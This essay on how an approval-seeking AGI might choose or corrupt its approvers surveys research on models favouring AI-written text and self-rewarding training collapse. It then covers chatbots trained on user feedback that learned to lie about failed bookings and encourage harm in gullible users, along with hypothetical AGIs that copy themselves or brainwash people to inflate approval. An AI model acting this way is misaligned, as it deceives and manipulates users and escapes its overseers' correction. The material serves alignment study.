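An AGI might not need copies if other AI systems liked its work more than people did. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. A person had written one description and a model had written the other. The models had to say which product or film they would recommend buying, or which paper they would include in a literature review. Human assistants made similar choices. This is how often each group picked the item with the description by GPT-4:

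| Item | Human assistants | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific paper | 61% | 78% |
| Film | 58% | 70% |

The models saw each pair once in each order, because some of them tended to pick whatever came first. The human figures are much less certain than the figures for the models because they come from only 13 assistants, with six working on each kind of item. For films described by GPT-3.5, people and models chose the AI-written option about equally often.

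Because the same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices, the data can also be used to test whether each model preferred its own descriptions. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found no clear sign of such a preference. After he adjusted for how appealing each model's writing was and how often each model chose AI text, models picked their own descriptions only about two percentage points more often than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis would probably have detected a five-point effect but could have missed a three-point one. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he says readers should take that into account.

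So these models, all from 2024 or earlier, seem to prefer AI writing. Other studies have found that models favour other models from the same company, by between 3 and 12 percentage points according to Żatuchin's survey. If later systems are similar, an AGI could get favourable judgments from its competitors' products without creating judges of its own. This might be harder to notice than the AGI copying itself, because a company that had ten AI systems from ten developers check its AGI's reports might think it had ten independent opinions.

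### When a model's own verdicts are the reward

Developers use models' judgments to train other models. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a set of written principles. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward for further training. People still write the principles, but they don't have to judge every answer.

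Other methods leave out even the principles. One rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Suppose it answers a maths problem sixteen times, and ten of its answers are 12. Those ten attempts get a reward of 1, the other six get 0, and the training makes the model more likely to answer 12. Nobody checks whether 12 is right, but the method can work if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one, because the right answer will then usually be the most common.

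*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat et al., 2025) found that training like this improved a model's maths at first, about as much as training on the correct answers did. After longer training, performance suddenly collapsed. The model had learned to give the same answer to every problem, which earned the full reward because all sixteen attempts agreed.

A later paper, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026), reports the same rise and fall with several rewards that a model generates from its own outputs. It argues that such training mostly makes a model more confident in what it already tended to say, which helps only if the model was already usually right.

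*Co-rewarding* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes two ways to make this kind of training more stable. In one, the model answers each question in two wordings, and its most common answer to one wording becomes the training target for the other. In the other, a more slowly updated copy of the model supplies the target answers. Both methods make it harder for the model to drift into consistent but meaningless answers, but neither detects when the model is confidently wrong.

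In these experiments, the training algorithm adjusted the model toward whatever scored well, and the model didn't seek its copies' approval. But an approval-driven AGI that learned from its copies' praise could have the same problem. If the copies learned from each other's praise too, they could all end up approving of work that was no use to anyone else. The AGI would also be harder to correct than the maths model, because there is an answer key for maths but not for whether an essay is wise or a joke is kind.

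### Two Claudes in conversation

Anthropic has seen something like this without any further training. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, the company had pairs of instances of the model talk to each other with little or no instruction about what to discuss. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other more and more. By the thirtieth turn, most of the conversations were about cosmic unity or something similar, and some had been reduced to emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model was given a particular task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

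Two copies of a chatbot may grow warmer toward each other because of how they were trained, which is a simpler explanation than that they enjoy each other's approval. Developers train chatbots to be warm and to build on what the other person says, so when two copies talk, each warm reply prompts a slightly warmer one. A human user would eventually change the subject or end the conversation. Anthropic's later system cards score new models for "spiritual behaviour", but those scores come mostly from tests in which another AI plays a human user, so they are weak evidence of how two copies behave together.

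In a second Anthropic case, Project Vend, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office and kept giving customers discounts. For the project's second phase, which Anthropic wrote up in December 2025, the company added an AI manager called Seymour Cash to keep Claudius focused on profit. Anthropic found that the two sometimes chatted through the night about topics such as "eternal transcendence". Discounts fell by about 80%, but when Claudius asked permission to be lenient with customers, Seymour approved about eight times as many requests as it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

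Anthropic suspected that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. A manager with that training may tend to approve polite requests from anyone, so Seymour's approvals don't show that it favoured Claudius because they were both Claude. To test this, Anthropic could have sent Seymour the same requests from a human shopkeeper, or given Claudius a manager that ran on another company's model. But the reason Seymour said yes would hardly matter to an AGI looking for easy approval.

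### Votes on a social network for machines

Studying how approval spreads through a crowd takes more than two models. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post, comment and vote on each other's posts, while people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents seemed to be founding religions and complaining about their owners.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 369,000 posts and 3 million comments from roughly 46,000 active agents. Much as on human social networks, a few posts got most of the attention, and interest in each post faded with time. But upvotes and discussion didn't grow together as they usually do among people, so an agent's upvote may not mean what a person's does. An agent may vote because it was instructed to take part, and nothing suggests that the agent receiving the vote finds it rewarding.

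It's also unclear how much of this the agents did by themselves. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li looked for human involvement in the timing of posts, because many agents wake up at regular intervals and a person giving instructions interrupts that rhythm. None of the viral episodes Li examined came from an account that was clearly acting without human direction. Four accounts, apparently coordinated, produced about a third of the comments in the data.

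So Moltbook is poor evidence of what a society of machines would admire, though it is better evidence of how easily a few people can look like a crowd when accounts are almost free.

### Why copies break the count

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. Some networks protect a file by storing copies on several computers that belong to different people, so that no one person can destroy it. But if one person secretly runs all of those computers, that person can destroy every copy. In 2002, John Douceur argued that under realistic conditions a network can't rule this out without a trusted authority to verify identities. The network could make every participant solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, but someone with ten times the computing power of the weakest participant could still pose as ten people.

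The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a similar problem for elections in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If digital minds had one vote each and could copy themselves in minutes, the side that could afford the most computers might win.

An approval-driven AGI could do the same to its own reward. Suppose fifty developers, each with weight 1, are unhappy with it (−0.4). It makes 1,000 copies of itself, which also have weight 1 and are pleased with it (+0.8):

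| How the reward counts approval | Developers only | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up everyone's approval | −20 | 780 |
| Averages everyone's approval | −0.40 | 0.74 |
| Adds it up, but all the copies share a weight of 1 | −20 | −19.2 |

Averaging doesn't help much, because the copies outnumber the developers. Sharing one weight works much better, since the thousandth copy then adds nothing.

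In an election, such a rule might be unfair to the copies, because if they can suffer, a thousand of them may have a thousand times as much to lose as one. The case for counting each copy's approval in full is much weaker. A father can care about all six of his children without relying on their approval to judge his cooking. An AGI could give full weight to each copy's welfare and almost none to its approval.

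But somebody has to decide what counts as a copy. The AGI could give each one a new name, a different taste in music and a few weeks of separate training. Designers could instead discount approvers according to how similar their judgments are. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the size of the group and ρ is the average correlation between two members' judgments. A thousand copies count as about 1.1 independent opinions if the correlation is 0.9, and about 91 if it is 0.01.

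The AGI would then have a reason to make copies that all approved of it but disagreed about everything else. Designers could respond by measuring only how similar the approvers' opinions of the AGI were, and they might have to include other companies' systems, given the shared taste that Laurito and colleagues found. But the formula only measures agreement, and people can agree for good reasons. If the AGI recommended a dangerous drug and a thousand doctors objected because they had all read the same trials, it would count their objections as little more than one.

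## Changing people so that they approve

An AGI could alter existing people instead of building new admirers. A copy of the AGI might fail the gate that decides whose approval counts because it has no face, but a person whose mind the AGI has changed would still look and sound like a person. Her delight would also be sincere, so an AGI that discounts faked praise would have no reason to discount hers.

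### Adoring fans

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes voices this worry through an imagined pessimist on his shoulder. The pessimist starts from a theory, popular among some people in Byrnes's field, that humans mostly act to raise their future prestige. He thinks supporters overstate how much the theory explains, but that the motive is real and sometimes very strong. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with the same motive "would brainwash humans into adoring fans". It would then rebuild their brains to feel more adulation than anyone has ever felt. In the approval formula, this means raising everybody's approval to +1 and then raising the maximum.

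The agent could change people so that they approve only if it had enough power and wanted their future approval, however that approval came about. Byrnes thinks an AGI that wanted only immediate approval would flatter people instead.

For an AGI to gain approval by changing people, the changed people would also have to keep counting as approvers. Designers could try to write a rule that excluded them, but humans don't seem to follow such a rule themselves. For example, a man who has spent years persuading his wife to like his poetry still enjoys her praise.

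Finally, no other motive in the agent would be strong enough to stop it. Most people would be disgusted by the idea of drugging their friends into admiring them, which suggests that humans do have such a motive. The pessimist suspects that what mainly holds them back is a lack of power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies so safe that it might never picture getting caught. On this view, the wish for approval makes people cooperate only while others are strong enough to catch and shame them.

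### An audience that nobody can brainwash

Byrnes's imagined optimist accepts that some desires work this way. But he says that people also act from pride, and that no one can influence some of the audiences they imagine, such as cartoon characters. For example, a woman who returns a lost wallet because Jesus would approve can't win his approval by changing his mind instead.

Byrnes gives the full argument in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed IDA, a family of training methods that Byrnes doubts would work very well. But Byrnes wants to save a related idea of Christiano's, the "approval-directed agent", and explains it with a comparison that the researcher Abram Demski made in 2018.

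An agent trying to get a high score from a scoring program may rewrite the program to give high scores. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan with the current program, which will usually give a low score to a plan to rewrite it. Similarly, an agent trying to get a high rating from a person may manipulate her. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge every plan by what she thinks of it now, since she thinks brainwashing her is a terrible idea before it has happened.

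A real person couldn't judge every plan the AGI considers, because even one human considers millions of plans a year. The AGI would need a learned imitation of her, which might be wrong about what she thinks. She might also have no opinion about some plans. If the AGI was inventing nanotechnology and considered a step she had never heard of, even an accurate imitation of her wouldn't know whether it was a good idea.

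Byrnes thinks human pride shows that a mind can nevertheless work roughly like this. He imagines that Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. So the plan seems bad to Alex even if he is sure it would succeed and very much wants Hugh's approval. Byrnes admits in a footnote that Alex might still trick Hugh if other considerations outweighed this one.

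If an AGI admired Hugh in the same way, the Hugh it imagined would object to brainwashing the real one. But this protects the real Hugh only from things the imagined Hugh would mind. The imagined Hugh would hate for the AGI to drug the real Hugh's coffee, but he might not mind if its advice became a little more charming every month.

The pessimist has a similar worry about social norms. An agent that wanted some outcome but also wanted to respect society's norms might gradually shift the norms until they allowed that outcome. The optimist replies that human culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas a single superintelligence could see where its behaviour was leading and disapprove. Byrnes doesn't think the problem is unsolvable in principle, but he doesn't know how to balance these motives.

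### Whether pride needs real people

The pessimist also doubts that an imagined audience is enough in the long run. He thinks people need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught, and that their thinking and behavior go badly wrong when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others, as happened with some cult leaders. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One case is weak evidence, especially since Lee still had to deal with elections and foreign governments. The optimist adds that if humans do need occasional contact with real critics, programmers might find whatever causes this need and adjust it in an AGI.

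The pessimist expects a dilemma that Byrnes describes for any system that tells an AGI what is good or bad. If the AGI keeps correcting its imagined Hugh to match the real one, anything that changes the real Hugh, including the AGI's own influence, also changes the imagined Hugh who judges what is good or bad. If the AGI stops, the imagined Hugh goes out of date. He has no views on later inventions, and as the AGI's understanding of the world changes, his old views may no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes leans toward continuing the corrections, as happens among humans.

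A reader of the *Act-based* post made the related objection that a fictional character can't correct someone when the approval they imagine differs from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was only trying to understand something that some people sometimes do, not offering a plan. He thinks some people act from pride even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it.

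He concludes in the *Notes* that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent's motivations are set up in the right way. He bases this largely on introspection. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly cares if he annoys people by disagreeing with them, as long as he is confident that he is right. So he thinks he is mainly protecting his self-image as honest and correct, and he hopes a truth-loving AGI would do the same.

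One reader suggested that being right may come with a faint expectation that others will eventually agree. If so, a truth-loving AGI might still want future approval from others. It could try to earn that approval with good arguments, but changing people's minds by other means might be quicker.

### Systems that act on their audience

Researchers can already test whether existing learning systems change or exploit the people who determine their scores.

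Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a program that recommends news and gets credit for predicting what its users will click. It can earn more credit by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. For example, inflammatory stories might drive away moderate readers and leave those with extreme views, which resembles choosing approvers. The stories might also change what the remaining readers like.

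The researchers built simple tests in which a learner could improve its score honestly or by changing the task it would face next. In one test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, and a bad guess about one made the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary training didn't lead learners to use this trick. But they could fail the test badly by using it when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happened to make its future task easier would score better, so the process would copy it.

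On a simulated news site, adding population-based training made users' interests drift sooner, faster and further. One attempted fix was to move learners between copies of the same environment so that none stayed long enough to benefit from changing it. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

The researchers programmed the simulated readers to change, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real readers would change. But it does show that a system may leave its audience alone only because its training doesn't reward the long-term benefits of changing them. A developer trying to improve the training could accidentally remove that protection.

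Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested language models. They took a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users:

| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
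| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had worked, or put the user off going |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The chatbot learned these habits within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

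In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice. They described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sensible advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't say who was gullible.

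Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model, so a developer who checked only average behaviour could miss the harm.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. It improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, though, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

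When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. But if training can distort a model's reasons like this, it might also distort an AGI's imagined Hugh until he approved of whatever had been rewarded.

These results depend on simulated users, and the researchers call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns. The chatbot mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had. The advice setting comes closest to the adoring-fans argument, because the chatbot gained by changing what users did next. But nobody tested whether it could change a person's mind for long.

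Two 2025 cases with real users, Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbots and OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update, make the simulations a bit more believable.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the particular paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. Hiding the judge's identity would be much harder with an approval-driven AGI, because its reward depends on what particular people think.

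### Which version of a person to ask

Designers couldn't just forbid an AGI to change people's minds, because good teachers and honest critics do that too. People also disagree about which changes are legitimate. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes jokes about how we describe these changes: "I was enculturated, you got indoctrinated, he got brainwashed".

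Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that the problem remains even if an AI knows exactly what each version of a person wants. Designers still have to decide which version should score the AI's actions.

Suppose an AGI spends six evenings with Maria (the numbers are invented). If they do crosswords together, she is mildly pleased each time (+0.3). The AGI could instead spend every evening telling her that her friends are fools and that only it understands her. She dislikes this on the first evening (−0.5), but it changes her, and from the second evening on she loves it (+0.9). Without that change, she would have rated every one of those evenings −0.5.

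| Who scores the six evenings | Crosswords | Turning her against her friends |
|---|---|---|
| Maria as she is on each evening | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Maria as she is at the end | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Maria as she was at the start | 1.8 | −3.0 |

If Maria scores each evening as it happens, the AGI gets more reward by changing her. It gets even more if the changed Maria scores everything at the end.

Making the AGI shortsighted would help in some cases. If it looked only two evenings ahead and Maria scored each evening as it happened, crosswords would score higher, 0.6 to 0.4. But if she gave her score at the end, changing her would lead to a higher score after a single evening. Shortsightedness can also cause problems. For example, a recommender that considers only the next click may choose clickbait, even though users will trust it less later.

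Carroll and colleagues also consider a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. They prove that if the person's current self scores each moment, and the changed person would on average give the AI higher scores than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always do best by making the change.

Letting the original Maria score everything would protect her from this AGI. But suppose the AGI played her jazz instead, and she hated it on the first evening and loved it from the second. The numbers would be the same, so the AGI would never play it. Carroll and colleagues make this point with an AI that can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. With the same numbers but a different story, the same influence can seem desirable.

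The original Maria may also be a poor judge. If she had joined a cult a week before she got the AGI, the AGI would treat her devotion as the standard and try to restore it whenever she began to have doubts.

Having the original person score the AI doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave that person unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An AI that counted only his original wish would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

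They compare eight ways of choosing who does the scoring, and find that each either encourages some bad influence or can make the AI too cautious to be useful. One way is to use the views a person would have developed without the AI. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it leaves no room for the AI to help someone develop better views than they would have reached alone. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person would like the action at least as much as the AI doing nothing. That would stop the AGI from turning Maria against her friends, but it would also rule out the jazz, because the original Maria disapproves of both.

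Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may help to let people judge the change itself as well as its results. Maria might be happy for an AGI to change her taste by playing records for her, but not by cutting her off from her friends. The AGI would have to ask her beforehand, since afterwards she might approve of whatever it had done. But an AGI that could talk Maria out of her friendships could probably also persuade her to give permission.

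## Deciding who belongs to the approver set

Asking Maria's permission before changing her taste in music assumes that her opinion counts. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) splits this kind of problem into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them).

Baum writes about the values an AI acts on, not about rewards, but the same questions of standing, measurement and aggregation arise for an approval-driven AGI. Standing is the question of who belongs to the approver set, and measurement is the question of how the AGI estimates each person's approval. Aggregation covers how the AGI weights those estimates and whether it adds them up, averages them or combines them some other way.

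One of his examples is a driverless car that learns how fast to go from its passengers. The people who breathe its fumes have no standing. Measuring the passengers' views is also a problem. A passenger may be an environmentalist who likes to drive fast, so the car will speed if it learns from how she drives but slow down if it asks her how people ought to drive. When several passengers disagree, the car needs a rule for combining their answers.

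Designers can't avoid deciding who belongs to the approver set by letting the AI work it out, since the AI would first need to know whom to consult about that. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States and elsewhere, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Anyone with a human face

The simplest design copies the human gate and counts anything that looks and sounds like a person. Byrnes writes in the *Notes* that ordinary machine learning could handle this detection, and he is sure that good enough detectors of human speech already exist. People's own detectors also respond to charismatic animals. His gut feeling is that an AGI's detectors should respond only to people, and that animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to.

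The AGI also has to tell whether a person is pleased, and Byrnes considers three ways to make this possible. Programmers could give the AGI human-like emotions and let it recognise them in others. They could let it watch a lot of video, then look inside it to find and label the concepts of pleasure and annoyance it had formed, which is the option he leans toward. Or they could write those concepts by hand, but he suspects this makes little sense, because the hard part is how an emotion relates to everything else in the world, and the AGI has to learn that.

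Watching videos could make an AGI sympathetic but couldn't make it want approval, because the people on screen aren't reacting to it. Byrnes suggests using plain conversation to make it want approval. For example, someone asks the AGI to solve a problem and says "great!" when it does.

A detector of this kind counts the approval of whoever is talking to the AGI. Microsoft tried something similar in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, and those users soon taught it to be obscene. Tay had no drive for approval, but an AGI with one would be just as vulnerable to the influence of whoever reached it first.

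### Picking Hugh

Byrnes proposes that programmers choose the people whose approval the AGI finds rewarding. They could do this with a video classifier, a program that recognises who is on screen.

Goslings do something a little similar. In *Symbol grounding*, Byrnes suggests that a crude detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like and, during the few hours it is active, trains a second part of the brain to recognize this particular mother. An AGI's programmers could skip the crude stage and supply pictures of the right person.

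It isn't clear that this would keep everyone else out of the approver set. The classifier can identify who is on screen, but the drive Byrnes has in mind also responds to thoughts, and Bob came to admire wine lovers nobody had picked for him. An AGI that started with Hugh as its only approver might begin to care about Hugh's friends, or about people who shared its own interests. Programmers could limit the reward to moments when Hugh is visible, but that would lose most of what makes the human drive useful, since people behave well largely because of approval they only imagine.

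The name Hugh comes from Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent. In Christiano's version, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest rating. Only Hugh's approval counts, so there is no need to combine the approval of several people. Approval here means Hugh's considered judgment rather than his immediate reaction.

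Christiano thought this design would fail gently. If Hugh were too bored to rate the actions carefully, Arthur would do mediocre work, whereas an agent with a badly chosen goal might fight its owner. Hugh could also approve of a wiser overseer taking over from him. But his judgment about his successor would then be very important, because a clever enough manipulator might only have to fool him once.

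Even if Hugh were wise, nobody else would have a say. Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that much research on aligning AI with human values is about learning the values of one person, which amounts to giving standing to that person alone. This is a reasonable simplification for research, but with an AGI that could affect everybody, it would give people a strong reason to fight over who takes Hugh's role.

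### Seeming honest to the right person

Byrnes doubts his own proposal for a different reason. Choosing Hugh determines whose approval the AGI wants, but not which of Hugh's reactions it learns to bring about.

Suppose Hugh values honesty, and he praises the AGI a hundred times in its first month. It is honest on seventy of those occasions and hides a mistake that he doesn't notice on the other thirty. He also frowns ten times when it admits a mistake. Honesty then leads to praise 70 times out of 80, but seeming to have made no mistakes leads to praise every time, so the AGI has more reason to learn to seem faultless than to be honest.

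Byrnes thinks Hugh's inattention is only part of the problem. The impression the AGI makes on Hugh affects what he does in the next few seconds, so a system that learns by predicting what happens next will soon learn about that impression. Whether the AGI was honest may make no visible difference for months, so Byrnes expects it to seem honest before it is.

Programmers might get around this if the AGI happened to learn good ways of winning approval before bad ones. They could then stop that part of its learning at the right moment. Byrnes thinks the AGI is more likely to learn the bad ways first.

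So he prefers the desire-first route, in which the AGI's dislike of confusion has the same role as Bob's love of wine. That dislike alone doesn't make the AGI any safer, because almost any agent with goals will try to avoid being confused. He hopes the AGI would get excited when somebody explained something well, come to admire people who do that, and then take pride in being clear and honest itself.

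He thinks compassion may spread in a similar way. Everyone likes having compassionate people around, and this gradually becomes pride in being compassionate.

Byrnes's main evidence is his own character. He says his hatred of being confused explains his scrupulous honesty and his urge to tell people what he has worked out. He admits that he may like the plan partly because it is familiar, that someone who understood AI but had never met a human would not come up with such a convoluted scheme, and that he isn't sure how one of its main mechanisms works. His account is plausible for one kind of person, but nobody has tested it in a machine.

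The desire-first route also gives up some of the control that the classifier was meant to provide, because the AGI may find its own people to admire, as the puzzle-loving AGI did with the mathematician. But designers have more influence over what it is proud of than they do with the person-first route, where they choose the approvers but can't be sure what the AGI will do to please them.

Byrnes would keep some real approvers anyway. They are the people the AGI is supposed to share its discoveries with. He also thinks wanting the approval of real people has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, and bad ones, such as flattery. He describes the result as a messy balance between motives. He doesn't say how many approvers there should be or who should choose them.

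### A job instead of a person

Designers could give standing to a post, such as head of safety, instead of to Hugh. The AGI would then seek the approval of whoever held the post. A successor could take over if Hugh retired or fell ill, and other people could remove a bad overseer. But people would also have more reason to compete for the appointment, and somebody could gain control of the AGI's reward by changing the company's rules.

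AI companies already use roles to decide whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though the order isn't strict. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command, running from the company to developers to users.

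For Anthropic, a party's role matters more than what kind of being it is, so another AI agent can be a user or an operator. But if Claude directs copies of itself, it should treat their reports as information, not orders. It should also be suspicious of messages that claim to come from Anthropic. The company's official decision-making processes have final authority on questions of safety, so an employee who bypassed them wouldn't be acting with Anthropic's authority.

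These rules concern instructions, and a model can follow someone's instructions without wanting their approval. Anthropic writes that it doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval. Anthropic's list of principals might still be a starting point for an approver set, but it would need changes. A user can decide which language her letter should be in without being a good judge of whether the AGI is behaving well. People who aren't principals may also have the best reasons to disapprove, such as the tenant when a landlord asks for help writing an eviction notice.

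### Panels, raters and votes

A larger group would be harder to bribe or fool than one overseer. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it had a group of about 40 contractors compare the model's answers (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Most of them were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, usually only one contractor judged each comparison.

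OpenAI's researchers and customers also had a say, since the researchers wrote the instructions the contractors followed and the customers supplied many of the questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors didn't represent everyone who would use the model.

Designers could instead choose a panel at random from the whole population, but small panels would often leave out minorities. A minority that makes up 2% of the population would be missing entirely from 78% of random panels of twelve, and from 13% of panels of a hundred. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those principles. That gave the public some say over written rules, which is easier than having 1,000 people get to know an AGI well enough for their opinions to matter to it.

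Once there is more than one approver, the AGI needs a way to combine their reactions. Suppose it tells a joke to a panel of ten. Six people find it slightly funny (+0.1), three don't care, and one is badly hurt (−0.9). The joke would win a vote six to one, but the approval scores add up to −0.3, so an AGI that goes by the total should not have told it.

Adding up people's approval accounts for how strongly they feel, but it requires comparing one person's feelings with another's. If the AGI reads approval from faces, someone who smiles often will count for more than someone who rarely smiles. Some people also refuse to trade off certain values. Baum imagines one person who thinks polluting is always forbidden and another who thinks nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If both views had infinite strength, adding them up could not settle the disagreement.

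Majority preferences can form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose Ann ranks three plans A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so an AGI that wanted to please the majority would always have a reason to switch plans.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should learn from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's judgments into a group decision. Developers already combine judgments, often without choosing how. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik) observes that work on value alignment often combines people's values only implicitly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when raters differ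 in ways the system can't observe, standard training on their comparisons works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each rival ranked below it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) proves that, in the setting it studies, common methods can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second.

A fair panel might still reward the wrong behaviour. Byrnes points out that most people don't think it is kind or helpful to keep arguing with someone who would rather agree to disagree. An AGI that wanted a typical panel's approval might therefore drop the subject even when the panel was making a serious mistake.

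### Everyone, if they knew more

The most inclusive well-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it, an extremely advanced AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would act only where most people's wishes would agree under those conditions. In the same paper, Yudkowsky argued that an AI's programmers don't deserve a bigger vote than anybody else.

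It is unclear whom "existing humans" includes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the group includes embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. One option he considers is to begin with all living adults and let their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. That might work if the adults were generous, but those already included would decide whether to admit everyone else, as men once decided whether women could vote.

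Including some people might also make the result worse. Baum asks about murderers and tyrants, and notes that any rule for excluding them depends on ideas of madness and wickedness that have changed a lot over the centuries. The essay *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* considers extrapolating only a subset of humanity. It also recounts Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "last judge", a person of excellent judgment who could review the outcome and stop it if something had gone terribly wrong. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would give one person a veto, and designers would have to find someone they could trust with it.

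More thought also might not improve people's views. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong and that humanity should therefore die out. Most people who haven't studied the question would disagree, and Baum thinks they are right.

A rule that counts everyone alive also creates an incentive to kill people who disagree. Baum observes that someone who wanted such an AI to share his values could kill those who didn't share them, and the AI would then correctly report that society's values had changed. An AGI that averaged the approval of living people would have the same incentive to kill its critics, unless its other motives prevented it.

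Extrapolated humans are also hard to use as approvers for a brain-like AGI, because nobody can show it an example of one who is pleased. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to take a complicated description, such as what people would want if they knew more, and make it the goal of a brain-like AGI. He has better ideas for goals tied to feelings that actual people have.

### Some hard cases

This table shows how four of the designs would probably treat six awkward cases. An upload is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which nobody can make yet.

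| Case | Any human face or voice | Hugh, picked by classifier | A post or panel | Extrapolated humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone imitates Hugh on video | Counts as a person | Counts as Hugh | Needs to fake credentials too | Makes little difference |
| Hugh dies | Other people still count | Only imagined approval is left | A successor counts | Unclear whether he still counts |
| An infant | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, unless only adults do |
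| A dog | Might count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Only if humans want it to |
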